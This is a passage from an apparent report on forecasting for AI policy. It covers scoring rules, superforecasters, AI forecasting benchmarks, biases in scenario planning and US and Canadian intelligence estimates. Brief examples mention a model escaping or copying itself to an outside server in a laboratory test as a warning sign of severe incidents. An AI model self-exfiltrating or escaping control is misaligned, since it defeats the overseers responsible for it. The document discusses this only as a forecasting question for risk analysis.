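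According to Kokotajlo, a typical participant did about as well as someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale. The best superforecasters did about as well as someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time, which gives 0.13. Superforecasters were also more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were looking 100 days ahead.

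### Years and decades ahead

None of this shows that anyone can forecast the 2030s, and Tetlock's earlier research was less encouraging. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts from 1987 to 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend. Accuracy was highest among experts who drew on many small ideas and lowest among those who explained everything with one big idea.

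Kokotajlo reads the research as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. As the horizon lengthens, evidence about the particular case becomes less useful, so a sensible forecaster moves back towards the base rate. Forecasts can stay well calibrated when this happens, but the discrimination term in the decomposition shrinks towards zero. In the example above, the second forecaster's score would rise from 0.184 towards 0.24.

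The decline is slower for things that change slowly. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but it is hard to know beforehand on which subjects. It is not obvious that it would help with AI capabilities, since they change much faster than borders or nuclear arsenals.

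### Why rare events resist scoring

In the earlier example, paying for the minister's response unit made sense if the chance of a severe incident was above 2.5%. The decision could therefore depend on whether the minister trusts a forecaster who says 1% or one who says 3%. It will take a very long time to tell from their track records which of them is right.

Suppose both forecast the same n independent questions, and the true rate is 1%. On the Brier score, the winner is whoever is closer to the share of events that actually happen. The halfway point is 2%, so the 3% forecaster comes out ahead if luck pushes the observed share above that. The standard error of the share, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). For the halfway point to lie two standard errors above the true rate:

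2 × √(0.0099 / n) = 0.01, so n = 4 × 0.0099 / 0.0001 = 396

If the true rate is 1%, it takes about 400 questions for the Brier score to reliably separate a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 3%. About four of the events would happen, give or take two, and the worse forecaster would need more than eight to win. With rates a tenth as large, 0.1% and 0.3%, it takes about 4,000 questions. The logarithmic score does not solve the problem, since separating 1% from 3% with it takes nearly 600 questions.

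Nobody has 400 independent questions about severe AI incidents. Many possible questions would depend on the same few facts, such as how capable the leading models are, so their answers would tend to be correlated. A good forecasting record on other subjects is weaker evidence than it looks, because IARPA chose its questions to avoid rare events.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2022 that forecasting tournaments cannot measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues replied that this had never been their aim. They conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how rare events must be before this happens. But they countered that society cannot prepare fully for every catastrophe that someone can describe, so any decision to take precautions, like the minister's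 choice about the unit, implies a probability even if nobody states one.

They also argue that forecasters can help by predicting the more common events that precede rare ones. In a rough calculation, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms on 50% of harmless cases if it uses superforecasters, and 67% if it uses ordinary forecasters. For the minister, a useful warning question might be whether a model will copy itself to an outside server in a laboratory test within a year. Forecasters could build a track record on such questions, but someone would still have to judge how much a "yes" raises the chance of disaster.

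### Expert panels, crowds and machines

Governments have traditionally asked panels of experts for forecasts. In the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented at RAND in the 1950s, experts send their forecasts and reasons to a facilitator. The facilitator summarises the replies and sends them back, and the experts revise their answers until the group is close enough to agreement (OTexts, *The Delphi method*). Its critics include Sackman (1974) at RAND, who called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*.

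*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (RAND, 2026) compared a Delphi workshop with RAND's forecasting crowd on the question about deep ultraviolet machines and a harder one about extreme ultraviolet machines by 2030. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, the two groups named similar factors and the experts were slightly more accurate. This is very thin evidence, because only the first question had reached its deadline when the report came out in May, leaving at most one deadline outcome to compare. For example, a group that forecast 5% would score better than one that forecast 10% if the answer was "no", even if 10% was the wiser estimate.

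There is far more data on AI forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems "dataset" questions about published series such as share prices, and "market" questions from prediction platforms. In the first results, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public's had 0.121 (ForecastBench, 2025). By January 2026 the best AI systems were 0.017 behind the superforecasters, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the systems would catch up in November.

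By July, AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for an AI system. According to Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry in the ranking, superforecasters still placed first overall in July, scoring 69.3 on a scale where 50 is a coin-flipper's score and 100 is perfect.

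The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on later ones by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they worked under time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells superforecasters' services, but the tournament did find that teams improve accuracy.

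Some AI systems also use forecasts from human crowds. When ForecastBench's managers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, it submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system checks its forecasts against the market price, which improved its score in January by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap that then remained. An AI forecaster might do somewhat worse than its ranking suggests on questions that no market covers, which would include most of the minister's.

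Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points that summer, a gap far too small to be significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so for these bots, choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many.

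The minister's question is harder than any of these because it is about whether a response unit would reduce the damage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

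Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a response unit reduces damage. Governments might build these units mainly when they already expect trouble. Damage would then be more likely where a unit exists, even if the unit helps. In the real world, nobody can observe the same year with and without the unit. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

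## Does thinking in stories make people's judgement better or worse?

Stories tend to make people overestimate the chance of whatever they describe. Each added detail can make a future easier to believe, even though it makes that exact future less probable. But in a large randomised trial, forecasters became more accurate after a 45-minute course in thinking about scenarios. The course may have helped partly because it warned them about this tendency to overestimate. Planners mainly want scenarios to improve their plans, but the evidence that they do is weaker.

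### How detail misleads

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. But their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an average estimate (a geometric mean) of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

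The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) cite a version in which 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

People make this error more often when the details are causally linked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made the mistake when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man. Scenario planners deliberately write causal links into their narratives, so their readers are especially at risk of making this error.

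Critics reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that people make far fewer errors when asked how many out of 100. This is a good reason to ask officials about frequencies, but wording doesn't explain all the errors. In another experiment, 125 students bet on sequences of dice rolls for a real $25 prize, and 65% chose a sequence even though a shorter one on offer would win whenever it did.

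The Istanbul result is harder to interpret, because each group saw only one of the two events. People who saw the bare question may not have thought of Poland at all. If so, the other group got a useful idea from the story, and 0.14% may have been the worse estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story about a severe AI incident has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. A reader may find every step easy to accept, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A sceptic could make the same calculation for a detailed story such as *AI 2027*.

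The steps in a causal story are rarely independent. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a student in the top half of the class in mathematics is more likely than average to be in the top half in physics, so multiplying 50% by 50% underestimates the share of students in the top half in both.

In the AI story, many of the steps might depend on whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can, and that each step has a 95% chance if so and a 65% chance if not. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now:

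0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ = 0.299 + 0.007 = 0.306

That is about 31%, almost three times the sceptic's figure. But this reply works only if 80% is the chance of each step taken on its own. If 80% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, multiplication is correct and the answer is 11%. Links between steps can also make the story less likely. For instance, an early theft of a model might lead companies to tighten their security and prevent a later theft that the story depends on.

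For the minister deciding whether to fund an AI response unit, even a correct estimate of the story's probability is only a minimum for the incident's probability, because the incident could also happen in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can set such bounds, stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating its probability.

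They also warn that stories make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. A plan usually succeeds through a series of likely steps, any of which can fail in ways that each seem unlikely. Suppose the response unit must get eight things right, from noticing a copied model to persuading a foreign cloud company to shut machines down. If each has an independent 95% chance of going right, the unit succeeds 0.95⁸ of the time, or about 66%. A story in which everything works would sound convincing even though the unit fails about a third of the time.

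### Listing the possibilities

People also change their estimates when someone describes the same event in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of the total:

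s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of a description, or "unpacking" it, generally increases its support. Suppose an official gives "a severe AI incident by 2030" a support of 2 and "no severe incident" a support of 8. The official's estimate of the probability of an incident is then 2/10, or 20%. A colleague mentions a stolen model, an escaped model and an attack by criminals, which have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1. Support for an incident is now 3.5, so the estimate rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%, although the official has learned nothing new about the world. Listing ways for the next few years to go well would lower the estimate.

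If the theory is right, a one-sided set of scenarios will shift readers' estimates in one direction. The British government's 2023 AI scenarios, which included no largely benign future, may have led the departments that used them to see serious trouble as more likely.

Support theory does not fit all the evidence. It implies that a person's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to the same question add up to 100%. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, described in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

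### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock tried scenario exercises on some of the political experts he studied for *Expert Political Judgment*, asking them to imagine different futures for the Japanese economy and different ways for Canada to break up. In his 2006 Econlib review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. Anyone who bet on those numbers would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

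Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but the exercises misled them more, especially those who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd possibilities, which protected them here. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Tetlock's experts already overestimated the chance of change, so the exercises made that error worse.

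Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% does not undo the damage. In this invented example, the exercise increases the two dramatic outcomes much more than the dull one:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 80% | 51% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 15% | 48% | 30% |
| Canada breaks up further | 10% | 30% | 19% |
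| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The estimated chance of some kind of break-up rose from 25% to 49%. Tetlock's foxes made a similar adjustment. When he pointed out their inconsistency, they moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates. A planner who wants probabilities should therefore probably collect them before anyone reads the stories.

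Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, but it is less clear that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. Caplan says they did, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence as limited, which seems fairer. An exercise that makes change seem likelier will always appear to reduce accuracy if nothing changes, and two topics are too few to average out luck. Quebec's voters, for example, rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point.

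Some of Tetlock's exercises did help. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and exercises about actual past conditions partly corrected these memories. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

### The case for scenarios

Chermack and colleagues, themselves scenario researchers, argue that scenarios can counter overconfidence and narrow thinking. They cite research in which scenario planning helped leaders develop more flexible strategies and increased trust among participants.

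In experiments on overconfidence that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people who worked through scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is an improvement if their ranges were already too narrow, as people's ranges often are. Suppose an official gives 90% ranges for the cost of various AI incidents, and only half of those ranges contain the true figure. Wider ranges would be better calibrated. But ranges can also become too wide to be useful, so the widening alone does not show that judgement has improved.

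Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios offset people's tendency to ignore unlikely futures by using another bias, the conjunction fallacy, to make those futures feel plausible. If so, the effect of a scenario depends on the reader. The same story could help an official who has never considered an AI incident and mislead one who already thinks about such incidents constantly.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested something closer to planning in 2013. They studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. For example, a minister might fund a unit that "stops two incidents in three" but reject one that "misses one incident in three". In their experiment, scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions. That is encouraging, though such an experiment can't show how a real plan would turn out years later.

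Good forecasters also use stories, mostly to argue with each other. A superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed said that their forums commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the prevailing view, and Tetlock recommends using stories to counter other stories. But Kokotajlo considers it unpromising to write a detailed story and then judge its probability by how plausible it feels.

### A randomised trial

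The Good Judgment Project ran the nearest thing to a direct test during the first year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

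The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. From September 2011 to April 2012 the volunteers forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the new year, and they were scored on 85 questions.

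Both courses made forecasts more accurate, and probability training helped more. If the two courses were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur only 2.6% of the time. The table shows Brier scores (0 to 2, lower is better) for questions open for at least a month. Each score is a simple average across the three ways of working.

| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
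|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, while probability training helped throughout. Imagining possibilities might be most useful when there is little news to go on. That would be good for scenario planning, which deals with questions years before they are settled. But the differences are small, and the volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the pattern may partly reflect chance or selection.

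The project's later analysis of the same year found no difference between the two courses. Compared with no training, scenario training reduced the Brier score by 11% and probability training by 10%. This analysis included only 384 people, all of whom had attempted more than 30 questions. Trained volunteers tended to attempt fewer questions than untrained ones, so the cut-off may have made the groups less comparable. Scenario training probably improved these forecasts, but it is unclear whether it worked as well as probability training. The project combined the two courses the following year, so it never tested scenario training on its own again.

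The untrained group did not take a substitute course, so some of the trained group's improvement might have come from extra motivation. Kokotajlo raises this possibility and notes that trained forecasters made more predictions per question. Mellers and colleagues found that both courses still had an effect after they accounted for the timing and number of forecasts. Motivation is therefore less likely to explain all of the improvement, though motivated people might also think harder about each forecast.

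The course also differed from ordinary scenario planning by warning people not to overpredict change or give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the two errors most visible in Tetlock's exercises. The trial therefore suggests that people can learn to imagine more futures without losing accuracy if someone teaches them about these errors. It provides much less evidence about workshops where people write four vivid stories and never discuss probability.

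Average scores also give little weight to surprises, which matter a great deal to planners. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A method can therefore improve the average score and still do worse when a surprise comes, though one question does not show that training makes people worse at anticipating surprises.

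The trial's main limitation is that it did not measure plans or decisions. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the volunteers did not have to act on their answers. After a scenario exercise, the minister might still put the chance of a severe incident at 3% but have learned that the response unit would have no power over computers abroad. The minister could then fix the plan, but the improvement would not show up in any Brier score. A better test would randomly assign teams to prepare plans with or without scenarios, then compare how the plans perform in simulated crises that neither group has seen.

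### Do companies that plan this way do better?

Studies of companies measure results, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two studies of scenario planning and company performance in Britain, both of which they described as exploratory. For a 2018 study, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well companies were preparing for the future in 2008, then examined their results in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than average, and growth in their market value was 200% higher.

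Those effects are implausibly large for a planning method alone. Rohrbeck and Kum measured a company's whole approach to the future, of which scenarios are only one part. The 2015 profits can't have paid for the 2008 planning, but companies that were already doing well in 2008 could afford more planners and might have stayed ahead without them. Good managers might also both plan more and make more money.

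A legal requirement to use scenarios could allow a fairer comparison, because struggling companies would have to use them too. But companies might treat the requirement as "box-ticking", as Chermack and colleagues report many large Australian companies have done with climate scenarios. A study of the requirement could then measure the effect of paperwork rather than of scenario planning.

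## How well have intelligence agencies' long-range assessments done?

As far as anyone can tell, American intelligence analysts have been good at projecting slow trends 15 years ahead and poor at anticipating shocks. Their record is hard to measure more precisely because they seldom attached probabilities to their long-range judgements. Researchers have scored a large set of Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them very accurate, but almost all were for events less than a year away.

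### How analysts made Global Trends

The best-known public example of long-range intelligence is *Global Trends*, a series of seven reports that the National Intelligence Council published about every four years from 1997 to 2021. The Council, which produces strategic analysis for the US intelligence agencies, aimed the reports at policymakers early in each presidential term. Most covered the next 15 to 20 years. They were unclassified because, according to the 2017 edition, secrets are "not of much help in peering out beyond a year or two".

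The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) took 15 months to produce. Officials held two workshops on the main drivers of change and on alternative futures, then co-sponsored 13 conferences with universities, think tanks and other agencies. They settled on seven drivers, including population, technology and the role of the United States.

For population and natural resources, the Council mostly extended existing trends and had fairly high confidence in the results. For technology, economic growth and conflict, it summarised experts' opinions, which it called more speculative. An appendix described four alternative futures. The 2021 edition also began with trends, and ended with five scenarios for 2040 that were "not intended to be predictions".

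The Council explained these differences in confidence near the start of *Global Trends 2015*, but then used "will" for most of its projections. A reader who skipped the explanation would see a doubtful projection about economic growth worded as confidently as a population count.

### Three editions whose dates have passed

The first edition, published in 1997, covered the period to 2010. In the next edition, the Council acknowledged that it had not foreseen the financial crisis that began in Asia in 1997.

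*Global Trends 2015* did better on some subjects than on others:

| Projection made in 2000 | What had happened by 2015 |
|---|---|
| World population of 7.2 billion | About 7.4 billion |
| Energy demand up 50%, with enough supply | Up roughly 40%, with enough supply |
| Global growth back to the high rates of the 1960s and early 1970s | About 3% a year, compared with more than 5% then |
| "At best" a cold peace between Israel and its adversaries | Wars in Lebanon and Gaza |
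| More dire prospects for sub-Saharan Africa, partly because of AIDS | Serious wars, but falling AIDS deaths and growth of about 5% a year |
| Greater regional tensions over water | No agreed way to tell |

The population projection was the most accurate, but also the easiest to make, since most of the people who would be alive in 2015 had already been born. The growth projection was wrong, but the Council had hedged it by adding that a sustained financial crisis could undo it, so a defender could count the 2008 crisis as a success. The phrase "at best" in the Middle East forecast is a similar hedge, because it covers everything from a cold peace to a war.

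The overview of *Global Trends 2015* named information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology, but not AI. The Council expected "quantum leaps" in information technology, which could include AI but was too broad a forecast to have helped anyone prepare for it.

The third edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Mapping the Global Future*, came out in December 2004 and looked ahead to 2020. The Council correctly expected new powers to rise, especially in Asia. Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* quotes the Council as writing that some experts thought a new pandemic was "only a matter of time". The Council said a pandemic could spread rapidly from megacities with poor health care and halt global travel and trade for an extended period.

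That describes 2020 quite well, but the Council also took the response to SARS, a coronavirus outbreak in 2003, as a sign that the world was getting better at containing disease. It also expected poor countries to suffer the worst effects. By April 2021, the United States had more than 500,000 of the roughly 3 million reported deaths from COVID-19, although poorer countries probably left a larger share of their deaths unreported.

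The National Intelligence Council returned to pandemic risk in the 2017 edition of *Global Trends*, according to ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust*. In the 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, the Council conceded that it had "lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth" of a pandemic's "disruptive potential".

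Readers can easily give too much credit to a warning like the one in 2004. Suppose a report mentions 30 possible shocks, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. On average three will happen, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Anyone who later quotes only the passage that came true will make the analysts look far-sighted, whatever their skill. A fairer reviewer would list every projection before checking any, and would notice that the pandemic took up part of one short section on what might derail globalisation.

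The Council could have given a rough probability. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or three in a century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 years to 2020 was about 38%. There were two pandemics in that period, including a fairly mild influenza pandemic in 2009, so a useful forecast would have needed a threshold for severity as well as a date.

### The end of the series

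In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the Council that wrote *Global Trends*. Her office's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing "a partisan political agenda". Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The closure was also one of many cuts that the office expected would together save more than $700 million a year.

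Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, saying that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda.

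Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Outsiders can't settle it because the office scrapped the draft instead of publishing it, and the fact sheet contains no examples of the alleged faults. Conflict with the president's priorities is weak evidence of bad analysis, since one reason to commission a long-range assessment is to learn where current priorities might be wrong.

There seems to be no public long-range successor. The closest publication is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which has a section on AI but deals mainly with the following year. In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told IARPA, the research agency that had run the forecasting tournament, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. Reviving the series would also be slow. Straight Arrow News points out that each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration,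 so a new president who wanted one would have to start from scratch.

### What "likely" means

Even when analysts express a likelihood, readers may misunderstand it. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered this in 1951, after his office called a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. The colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

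Such misunderstandings can affect decisions. In 1961, American military planners put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers. Many analysts resisted, and Kent called them "poets". The US agencies eventually adopted a similar scheme in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 version allows seven levels of likelihood:

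| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scheme prevents the worst misunderstandings, but it is too coarse for some decisions. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, so the minister could not have told from it whether the risk was above the 2.5% that justified paying for the AI response unit. The scheme has no phrase for probabilities below 1%. The scale also differs between countries. In one Canadian forecast, "almost certain" meant 90%, which an American analyst would have to call "very likely".

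### Canadian forecasts that researchers could score

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined almost seven years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit's 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. These numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so officials who read the finished versions did not see them.

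The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts too vague to have a numerical probability or a clear outcome, along with a few others, which left 1,514. Outside experts decided what had happened in each case.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these cases. Their Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, breaks down as follows:

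0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

When Mandel and Barnes put back the vague forecasts, which had no numbers, and counted each as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it with the extremising formula described earlier. The best-fitting version (a = 2.2), which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose this version after seeing the outcomes, so it would probably help less with new forecasts. They advise other agencies not to copy it without first checking their own records.

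Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. They may hedge most when they expect the most criticism. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that American training makes this worse, because it warns analysts about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

The biggest limitation is the short horizon. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 59% of the forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. They also suspect many of the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were certain or nearly certain and were right. One forecast, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months,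 and most countries do not start a war in any given six months.

The uncertainty term of 0.240 is close to the maximum of 0.25, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that the questions were easy. The term depends only on the share of events that happened, which was roughly 40% or 60%. A list of easy questions, half with an obvious yes and half with an obvious no, would have an uncertainty of 0.25. The experts rated each question's difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could have influenced them. The best teams in IARPA's tournament had similar scores over similar periods, so the Canadian analysts may have been about as good as those teams, or may have had easier questions.

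Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score penalizes a missed disaster and a false alarm equally, so analysts whose only wrong forecast was about a world war would still have an excellent score.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal likelihoods in a larger sample of 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. Few other agencies could repeat this exercise today, because most do not track the accuracy of their forecasts (Mandel and Irwin 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

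### The prediction market that analysts ignored

The US agencies once collected numeric forecasts on a large scale. In 2010 they opened the classified prediction market that Good Judgment later beat, where staff traded in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. One insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited them. The National Intelligence Council took over the market but later returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. The funding ran out in 2020.

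Samotin and colleagues say the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but the evidence for this is doubtful. It comes from a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, who had to turn the reports' wording into probabilities to score them. They asked five analysts to forecast a question themselves, read the relevant report, and estimate the probability it implied. The market had a Brier score of 0.188, and the reports, as these readers interpreted them, had 0.252.

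Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also made the reports look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy. The readers' own first forecasts scored 0.194, about as good as the market, even though each reader worked alone. Kent's problem applies here too, because nobody can score a report without first deciding what its words mean.

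Doubts about accuracy were only one reason the forecasts were neglected. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or IARPA's tournament. Fifteen mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as having no office responsible for using the forecasts. Fourteen mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the tools were hard to use. One former analyst had assumed the market was for "people who were bored". The researchers found many of the interviewees through forecasting projects, so the wider intelligence community may have been even less interested.

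Another interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. That is often true, but the minister's choice depends on a much smaller difference. Forecasters who want officials to read their work could start by finding out what probability would change the decision.

Most similar projects have also ended. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 American government forecasting programmes since 1994 and gives closing dates for 11, though some were research projects meant to be temporary. The shortest-lived was probably the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, which officials cancelled in 2003, a day after its announcement, because of objections to betting on national security. The paper suggested a British government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a possible model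 for the United States. That platform has since closed, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, although a London think tank may revive its work.

A more modest approach is to add forecasting to techniques analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose this in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May 2026. For example, an analyst who had written a scenario about a stolen AI model could also estimate the chance of a theft within a year. This approach might make forecasting seem less threatening to analysts whose standing depends on their expertise.

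It would also combine a well-tested method with a largely untested one. Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* and found strong evidence for forecasting by trained people, but little evidence that scenario-based foresight works, partly because its practitioners have shown little interest in testing it. Better technique alone may not be enough. Many of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought analysts would start using the forecasts only when a senior official asked to see them.

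## How accurate have numeric forecasts of AI been?

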